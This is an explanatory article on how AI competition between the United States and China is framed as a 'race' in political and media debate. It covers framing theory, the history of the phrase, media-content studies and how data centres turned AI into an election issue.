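# How AI competition is framed as a race in public and political debate

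## What is a frame, and what is meant by an "AI race"?

The "AI race" is a common name for competition over artificial intelligence, above all between the United States and China. Politicians, company executives and journalists use it to describe who is ahead and to argue about what governments should do. The US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the plan called an American victory "imperative". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign of how far the idea has taken hold.

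Much of the talk of an AI race is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of it is about possible later stages, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary enough that a few researchers believe it has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

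People who describe AI competition as a race usually also make the race argument, which is that a government must adopt or avoid some policy because a rival would otherwise get ahead in AI. They have applied this argument to export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods abroad, in this case mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. They have also applied it to pre-emption, in which federal law overrides US state laws, arguing that many different sets of state rules would slow American companies down.

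### What a frame does

Scholars of political communication call this sort of description a frame. In the standard definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in order to promote a certain reading of the matter. Entman divided that reading into four functions: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgement and recommending a remedy. His own example was the "cold war" frame in American news. In that frame, certain foreign events, such as civil wars, were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, their atheistic aggression was the wrong to be condemned, and American support for the other side was the remedy. A text need not perform all four functions, and many sentences perform none.

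The decision whether to let an American company sell an advanced AI chip to a buyer in China illustrates these functions. The chip's speed, its price and the buyer's name are the same under every frame.

| | Race | Trade | Shared safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | China may close the American lead | American firms may lose a market | Dangerous AI may spread beyond anyone's control |
| Cause | Chinese developers' access to American chips | Controls that drive buyers to other suppliers | Development without common rules, in any country |
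| Judgement | Selling arms a rival | Refusing throws away income and influence | Selling without conditions endangers everyone, the seller included |
| Remedy | Refuse the sale and police the ban | Sell | Sell to states that accept joint rules, refuse the rest |

Each column is close to a position that people have argued for. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, want strict export controls to "protect the advantage" of American laboratories. They also quote David Sacks, speaking as White House "AI czar", who measured success by market share: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." (The "stack" is the chips, data centres and models together.) The safety column resembles "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes. Participating states would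 regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together withhold essential inputs from states that don't join.

Sacks talked of winning and losing while making a case about market share, so racing vocabulary alone is not enough to identify a speaker's frame. The race and safety frames can both lead to a refused sale, but they differ on what should happen next. Under the safety frame, China could end the refusal by accepting the rules, while under the race frame accepting them would not help, because the problem is China's progress itself.

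What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example was American news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War, which presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. It rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, because American political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for it. Entman also cited the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a frame gains great power once it is part of a standard term, because anyone who uses a different term risks sounding uninformed. "AI race" may have become such a term in Washington, where an official who doubts that there is a race has to dispute the phrase before discussing the policy.

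Sociologists call competition between opposing frames a framing contest. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on about 371,000 newspaper articles, 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and 57 interviews with people who work in AI. It identifies three main debates in which frames compete, including whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. The race frame bears directly on that debate because it implies that slowing down means losing.

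### Rewording the facts, or choosing other facts

In the most famous framing experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky varied only the wording of a choice between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the sure option was that 200 people "will be saved", 72 percent of participants chose it over a gamble. Only 22 percent chose it when the researchers wrote instead that 400 people "will die", which is the same outcome.

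Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, calls such pairs equivalence frames because they present the same information in logically equivalent ways. "America is six months ahead" and "China is only six months behind" would be one such pair. Emphasis frames direct attention to different aspects of an issue, as when one speaker on homelessness stresses children's rights and another stresses the cost of shelters. Race, trade and shared safety are emphasis frames because they give listeners different facts, for example about Chinese laboratories or about lost sales.

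Scholars disagree about which type of frame deserves study. Critics of emphasis frames argue that researchers cannot separate the effects of these frames from the effects of bringing a subject to mind. If support for chip controls rises after people read about a race, the metaphor may have changed their minds, or they may just have learned that Chinese models are close behind. Defenders answer that politicians seldom limit themselves to rewording, so studying only equivalence frames would miss most of politics. Brugman adds that even equivalent wordings can convey different information, since a speaker who says "only six months behind" also tells the audience that he is worried. The fifty-point swing in the disease experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how far talk of an AI race shifts opinion, which would have to be tested in separate experiments.

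### Four contests under one name

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen objects that the race metaphor suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser, and even a decisive advantage for the winner. How well the metaphor fits depends on which contest the speaker means, and at least four are called an "AI race".

Companies compete on products and for customers and capital, with profit as the goal. American firms compete with each other as much as with rivals across the Pacific. According to *AI and Arms Races*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. This competition has no finish line, because a company that leads this year still has to make sales next year.

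States compete for economic and military strength, which depends on using AI as much as on inventing it. Kahl and Mitre divide this rivalry into several parts, including adopting AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, adopting it in factories and offices, and supplying the underlying technology to the rest of the world. A country can lead in some of these while trailing in others. They judge that the United States has a narrow lead in the pursuit of AGI but a much weaker position elsewhere, such as in manufacturing, where China installs more industrial robots than any other country. They also list a "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety, as one that everyone should avoid.

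Armed forces compete in AI weapons and in military AI more broadly. In 2015 prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said there might be such a race "but we're not yet in it". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (CNAS, 2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, cites both statements. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a strategy to speed up American "military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame.

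Finally, there is the contest to build AGI or superintelligence first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended pursuing this goal through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. The metaphor of a finish line fits this contest best, at least if the first to arrive gains something that the second cannot get. Whether states are running this race is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, doubted in 2025 that it had begun.

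Treating evidence about one of these contests as proof about another causes confusion. A Chinese company's sales figures are weak evidence about Chinese weapons, and a high score on a reasoning test does not show that factories have adopted AI. According to the CEPA commentary, there are so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". When someone claims that a country is winning or losing, it is useful to ask who is competing and what they are competing for.

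### Why most scholars reject "arms race"

An arms race is a competition between states in which each builds up weapons in response to the other. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy and society, whereas a nuclear weapon is a specific military device. A missile loses much of its value when the enemy has a better one, but a hospital that uses AI to read scans more accurately keeps that benefit whatever hospitals in other countries do. They accept, however, that a wider technology race can include an arms race in military applications.

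Some of them therefore prefer "technology race", and Hatz describes one attempt to model it, by Stafford and colleagues (2022). Their model combines the trade-off between power and the risk of catastrophe in nuclear rivalry with features of a patent race, in which there is a reward for being first and nobody knows how far off success is. In the model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

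Scharre applied a stricter test, even to military AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* starts from the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more states, driven by their rivalry. Scharre concluded that military spending on AI was far too small to qualify. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and spoke of an "adoption competition". But the test misses private spending on models that armed forces can later buy. The argument from general-purpose use does not depend on budgets and has held up better.

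Rendall and colleagues nonetheless write of an "arms race" to superintelligence. The term makes sense if the first state to build such a system might be able to overpower the others. In that case, it would hardly matter that the technology also has civilian uses, such as reading hospital scans.

### Advantage, fear and exaggeration

That assumption rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into the debate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Such a lead is usually expected to come from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster until a small lead becomes an enormous one. The leader might then cripple an opponent's command networks, or find and destroy its nuclear submarines. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China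 AI Race* identifies belief in such an advantage as the dominant view in Washington's AI policy circles, where it supports aggressive export controls and a readiness to treat AI as a wartime mobilisation.

The technology writer Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, accepts that AI is important but doubts that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. He argues that Chinese laboratories are not years behind, so they would probably follow an American breakthrough closely, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. Many of them also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, similarly argues that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often pulls competitors along. These objections have force if a lead builds slowly, but much less if the explosion takes weeks.

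In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind, even if neither seeks domination. Washington may restrict chip exports to protect itself, and Beijing may read the restriction as an attempt to hold China back and spend heavily on its own chips, which then alarms Washington. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders cannot count it as they count planes or missiles. Each government has to guess at the other's AI capabilities, and a cautious government will err on the high side.

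Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence allows. In a much-cited case from 1960, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. A warning that later proves wrong was not necessarily inflated, because the test is the evidence available when it was made. A warning that sounds strange is not necessarily inflated either. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and insist that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

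### How an issue reaches the point of decision

A persuasive frame can still change nothing if few people care about the issue. Salience is how much an issue matters to people, as distinct from what they think about it. Someone may tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then vote based only on food prices. Entman used the word more narrowly, to mean how noticeable a piece of information is to an audience.

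An issue's salience can jump after a focusing event, a sudden event that draws public and political attention to it, such as the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 had a similar effect on some officials. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that concern about AGI grew among key members of the Biden administration after the release.

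Attention also fades. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first a problem exists without much public notice, though specialists may already be alarmed. Then some event alarms the public, but people are confident that society can fix the problem. Next, they realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. Interest declines as they grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, but the agencies and laws created during the period of excitement often survive, and the issue can return more easily than before. Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that most people do not suffer from directly.

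The political scientist John Kingdon asked why a government acts on a proposal at one moment and not at another. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three streams that run largely independently. In the first, officials come to see some conditions as problems, through statistics, crises or focusing events. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often for years, until a few look workable and acceptable. The third is politics, which covers elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. In the United States that pressure may come through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Policy is most likely to change when the three streams meet, an opportunity Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so advocates, whom he called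 "policy entrepreneurs", keep their proposals ready and look for a problem to attach them to.

The race argument can link separate policy issues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has opposed certain rules on copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. Copyright and Chinese power are old subjects with separate specialists, but the race argument presents a proposal about copyright as a response to Chinese power.

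## How did AI come to be described as a race with China?

People talked about an AI race before the rivalry with China. The 2015 open letter on AI weapons, for example, warned of an arms race without naming any country. Between 2016 and 2018, American politicians, executives and journalists came to treat China as the main rival. They have since changed their minds about what beating China would mean.

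### Two Go matches and a Chinese plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none in Wuzhen, China. Chinese authorities stopped broadcasters from showing the games live. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture investor in Beijing who had run Google China, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

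On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (then about 150 billion dollars). The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition". It also set a goal of having the first AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments in place by 2025, which American readers noticed less. Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year plan for the AI industry in May 2016, a year before Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo in Wuzhen.

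Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to China from the 2017 plan, but some politicians were worried earlier. At a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2016, Ted Cruz warned against "ceding leadership in developing artificial intelligence to China, Russia and other foreign governments". Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) cites this as an early case of the race frame, though the quoted words refer to leadership rather than a race and name Russia alongside China. By 2025 Cruz was more direct, saying "The way to beat China in the AI race is to outrace them" at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites.

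The Chinese plan focused this general worry on one rival and one date. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington audience that the Chinese would catch up by 2020 and be "better than us" by 2025. "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI," he said. Schmidt presented this as what the Chinese government had announced, but he was treating targets as forecasts, and a target is weak evidence of what a government will achieve. He also overstated the target for 2025, which was to lead only in some areas.

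The phrase "AI arms race" spread quickly. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018 that a Google search for it would have found fewer than 300 results before 2016. By late 2018, a new article on the subject was appearing in a press database almost every week.

### Rulers of the world, superpowers and a cold war

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge, but people who quote him seldom mention this. Russia was a minor developer of AI, so the remark revealed little about Russian capabilities. Others found it useful because it expressed the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in one sentence and came from the head of a nuclear power.

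Two Cambridge researchers were already uneasy about this kind of language. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, accepted that it reflected real changes, such as competition between companies for scarce researchers and China's ambitions for global leadership. They then separated three dangers that are easy to confuse:

- Race talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages suspicion and makes it harder to discuss safety and shared benefits.
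- An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict.
- A race that someone wins could leave a single group in control of a technology powerful enough to transform the world.

Evidence about one of these dangers doesn't settle the others. If China were not racing, the warning about race talk would be more urgent, because American speakers might provoke a race that nobody had started. Someone certain that a race is under way can still doubt that any country should be allowed to win it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to promote other descriptions of AI development that would encourage collaboration. Their paper won a best-paper award. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh then directed, said the award was sponsored by an organisation of the world's leading AI companies.

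Kai-Fu Lee reached a much larger audience with *AI Superpowers* in September 2018. He argued that an age of discovery, in which a few elite researchers made the breakthroughs, had given way to an age of implementation, in which large numbers of engineers apply known methods. Implementation rewards plentiful data, determined entrepreneurs and government support, and he thought China was strong in all of them. The contest he described was mainly commercial, and he expected the United States and China to take most of the profits between them. His premise that the age of discovery had ended has since weakened, because the large language models behind ChatGPT came from a few laboratories with enormous computing power.

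In June 2018 the British investor Ian Hogarth published an essay called "AI Nationalism", a term he coined, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). He predicted that governments would protect their own AI companies, restrict foreign takeovers and limit the movement of talent as AI became more important to their economies and armed forces. He asked whether Britain would have been better off if DeepMind had remained an independent British company. His forecast applied to any government with ambitions in AI, including those with no chance of leading the field.

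By then commentators were also writing about an "AI cold war". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that this description was driven mainly by securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat serious enough to justify exceptional measures. AI is easy to present this way because the same methods have civilian and military uses, so an official can see commercial progress in China as a danger to national security. Critics in the literature argued that the cold war comparison exaggerates China's capabilities, serves the interests of technology companies and defence contractors, and divides the world into two camps, overlooking everyone else who develops AI.

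Chinese leaders used competitive language too. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was strategically important for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. He was describing a contest for technological and industrial strength, whereas Putin had said that the leader in AI would rule the world.

### How common was race language?

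In August 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Mainframes*, a count of articles that used a "competition" frame, meaning they described AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies. It covered more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the defence news site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. The frame included language that was military ("arms race"), historical ("Sputnik moment"), territorial ("supremacy in Europe") or about resources ("battle for talent"), as well as other kinds of rivalry. The researchers also coded whether each article used the frame to motivate a change in the status quo, explain the state of the world or criticise the frame itself.

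The number of articles that framed AI as a race grew after 2012, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the frame to explain. A rising share used it to motivate or criticise, which was more common in Defense One, which mixes news with opinion, than in Reuters. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Outside the United States, the people who did so most often came from the French and Russian governments.

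The 2015 peak does not fit well with the view that China's 2017 plan set off the talk of a race. The peak may have occurred because AI was still a small subject in 2015 and the dispute over autonomous weapons made up much of the news about it. As coverage spread to many other topics, the number of race stories could have grown while their share fell. The competition frame also includes rivalry between companies and between any pair of states, so it is impossible to tell from the figures when China became the main opponent.

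*Mainframes* measured only one frame. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) compared that frame with three others. It used a much larger collection of 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources, and 125,567 of those articles mentioned AI. The other three frames were "Killer Robots", about autonomous weapons; "World Without Work", about machines replacing human labour; and "Economic Gold Rush", about the wealth AI might create.

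| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

The competition frame's share peaked in 2015, then fell, and had levelled out by 2020, when the frame appeared about as often as the other three combined. The researchers suggested that foreign-policy specialists hardened their language between 2012 and 2015, and that general-interest outlets then picked up the idea of a competition while the specialist press moved on to more varied coverage. The timing fits that account, but the researchers did not trace the phrase from specialist to general-interest outlets.

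The count has large gaps. Only 2.6 percent of the AI articles contained any of the four frames, and many of the rest were ordinary financial reporting or product news. To find the competition frame, the researchers searched for words such as "battle" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, which misses longer descriptions of a race. They checked a sample of 250 articles and found six in which the search had overlooked a frame. At that rate, the search would have missed a frame in nearly 3,000 of the about 122,000 articles where it detected none, almost as many as it found. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* were not in the database.

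Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 30 percent of the 1,702 competition articles, with 380 coming from PR Newswire alone. Much of the "race" language in this count therefore came from companies writing about themselves and their markets. Imbrie and colleagues noted that the frame covers business competition as well as geopolitics, and suggested that future studies separate them.

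*The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a later study, used software to infer the lesson of each of 12,924 news stories published since 2022 in North America, the Middle East, China and India. North American stories emphasised caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration. The study did not count race language, but this finding is a reason to doubt that the race framing dominates American coverage of AI.

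The evidence for Congress is qualitative. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and identified AI nationalism as one of their themes. Speakers described China as both a rival and a model to avoid. The head of one AI company, for example, cautioned senators against adopting Chinese regulations. By January 2026 Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, was worried that talk of a race with China was overused. Roll Call quotes him as telling a hearing that it was "commonplace" to say America must win the race, and he wondered what strategies lay behind the statement.

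### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Eric Schmidt chaired it. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that without action the United States would probably "lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade", and complained that the government "still operates at human speed, not machine speed". They recommended more federal money for AI research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

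Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* treats the warning about leadership as a declaration that the country was in an AI arms race. That overstates the warning, which concerns AI as a whole, and leadership can be commercial or scientific. The report's military recommendations fit the description better, because they rested on the fear that Americans with older tools might one day have to fight an enemy armed with AI.

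Other critics objected to how the commissioners portrayed China. Kerry Mackereth argued in "AI Nationalism", a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, that the report supported the idea of an inevitable and just clash of civilisations. She thought concern about Chinese surveillance and repression was urgent and necessary, but she said the language of an AI arms race draws on the "Yellow Peril", an old Western image of Asian people and states as inherently threatening. Her argument explains why some audiences find the race frame persuasive, but it does not show whether the commission's estimate of Chinese progress was right.

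The race frame had been a theme of speeches and sponsored articles, but the commission, a body created by Congress, adopted it as a finding and attached a list of measures. The AI Now Institute has described the wider change as one from "a sporadic talking point" to "an increasingly institutionalized position". Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission, later joined the White House, as did Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. A *WIRED* investigation cited by Transformer traced the key work on chip export controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office, including these three. CSET also published *Mainframes*, which had warned that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals".

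### Winning as getting there first

The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

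In public, officials justified these controls by pointing to Chinese weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. According to Transformer, another motive was the belief that AGI was coming and that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. This motive is easier to document for the years after October 2022 than for the controls themselves, because ChatGPT, which made senior officials more concerned about AGI, came out a month after the controls. By January 2025, Axios reporters who had spoken privately with Biden's senior officials concluded that every move had aimed to keep China "from beating us to the AI punch". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the passage, which is the reporters' summary of several conversations and doesn't specify whether the concern was AGI or a more general lead.

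The argument linking AGI to chips is that if AGI arrives suddenly and brings a decisive strategic advantage, being ahead at that moment matters most. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and those companies depend on American technology. The United States could therefore delay China at the decisive time by refusing to sell it chips. The argument is weaker if progress is gradual, or if Chinese developers find ways to do as much with fewer chips.

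AI companies changed their language in the same period. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how the leading laboratories moved over the following years from talking about benefits for all humanity to talking about rivalry with China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned in 2024 that if China took the lead, it could force American companies to hand over user data. Werner thinks the motive for this shift was partly commercial but also sincere, since Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already described AI as a winner-take-all contest in their early writings.

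The fullest statement of this view is "Situational Awareness", a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. He expected an intelligence explosion to follow, compressing a decade of progress into a year or less, and the resulting superintelligence to give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. He argued that China could still compete by building power stations and data centres quickly and by stealing models and methods from poorly guarded American laboratories. He wrote that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He called for far better security at the laboratories and a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity supply, and he expected the government to take charge of the effort eventually.

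He argued for speed partly on safety grounds, saying that a country with a two-year lead could spend some of that time making superintelligence safe, while one with a two-month lead would have to press on. His critics think that pursuing a lead makes rivals hurry.

*Against racing to AGI* describes Aschenbrenner's essay as reportedly influential in American policy circles. Unusually for a description of a race, the essay portrays China as not yet fully competing. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI later. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that the narrative of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's history, so his account and Transformer's are not independent.

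His conclusion is plausible for that narrative but would be wrong about AI competition in general, which the State Council, Xi and Putin all described in their own words. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, the harm Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned race talk could cause.

### Winning as supplying the world

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His administration continued to describe AI as a race but changed what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

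Selling an advanced chip to China helps a rival if the race is to build AGI, but if the race is for market share, refusing the sale may push a customer towards Chinese suppliers. Sacks, who defined the race by market share, argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. His definition also makes success easier to observe, because sales can be counted every quarter, while nobody can say how close a country is to AGI. Its drawback is that there is no point at which a country has won.

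The White House's July 2025 plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", relies largely on this second meaning. It opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It then ties winning to having the largest AI ecosystem, which it says will let a country set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem here means interdependent companies, chips, models, software and users. By this standard, the United States could reach AGI first and still lose the race if most of the world built its services on Chinese models.

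Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* counts more than 90 policy actions in the plan, under three headings: faster innovation, new infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and international diplomacy and security. Under the third, the administration proposed exporting complete packages of American hardware, models, software and standards to allies. It called failure to meet their demand an "unforced error" that would drive them to America's rivals. The same chapter also calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, so the administration kept the older aim of holding China back alongside the new aim of supplying allies.

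The plan's opening line about global dominance had an effect abroad within days. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the line made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it fits the mechanism Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind, in which talk of a race weakens the people who might help prevent one.

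Both meanings of winning were still in use in Washington in 2026. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill in March to track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, its chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race" and that giving China any capability at all was "nonsensical". Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, told Roll Call that one theory of how to compete was to stop China from developing the technology and the other was to make it depend on American technology. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

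## How did frontier AI become an election issue?

American officials had described AI as a race with China for years before most voters paid much attention to frontier AI. Voters became interested between 2023 and 2026, for different reasons. The researchers who first warned about AI feared machines that people could not control, but by 2026 the residents who packed local meetings were complaining mainly about noise, water and electricity bills.

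### From researchers to governments

Before 2022, the people who worried about advanced AI were mostly academics, some laboratory staff and the charities that funded them. Andrew Yang, a businessman, ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination warning that automation would destroy jobs, but he won no delegates. Imbrie and colleagues found few press articles about machines replacing workers.

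ChatGPT gave millions of people direct experience of the technology, and two public statements followed within six months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and did not mention China. No major laboratory stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed it, so politicians could no longer dismiss extinction as a worry of people outside the industry.

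Public concern about AI and legislative attention to it both rose that year. The polling organisation Pew found that 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52 percent in August 2023. Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of dozens of countries in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. ChatGPT's release and the two statements came so close together that their effects can't be separated.

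In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test such models.

The summit did not make AI an issue for voters. AI was a minor subject in the 2024 presidential campaign, and the public was becoming less worried about it. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes improved for two years in surveys by Bentley University and Gallup. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good then rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in 2026, by which time people had more immediate complaints.

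### Jobs, electricity bills and data centres

The newest and largest data centres, which are buildings full of computers, train and run AI models. Some use as much electricity as a city. They made AI a local issue that residents could raise with a county board or utility regulator.

Electricity costs were a key issue in the November 2025 elections for governor in New Jersey and Virginia, according to *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. In Georgia, Democrats unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities. Georgia Power had raised its rates six times in two years, and a typical household was paying 175 dollars a month. The company also wanted to spend 15 billion dollars on new generating capacity, mainly for data centres. Peter Hubbard, one of the winning Democrats, questioned whether data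 centres would pay their share. Data centres were only one cause of rising bills across the country. Analysts also cited work to modernise the grid and protect it from extreme weather.

Opposition to AI data centres was widespread by the following spring. In May 2026, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed one in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* showed angry residents in Minnesota, Virginia and New Jersey. At one meeting, a woman told officials to end a project, resign or face legal action.

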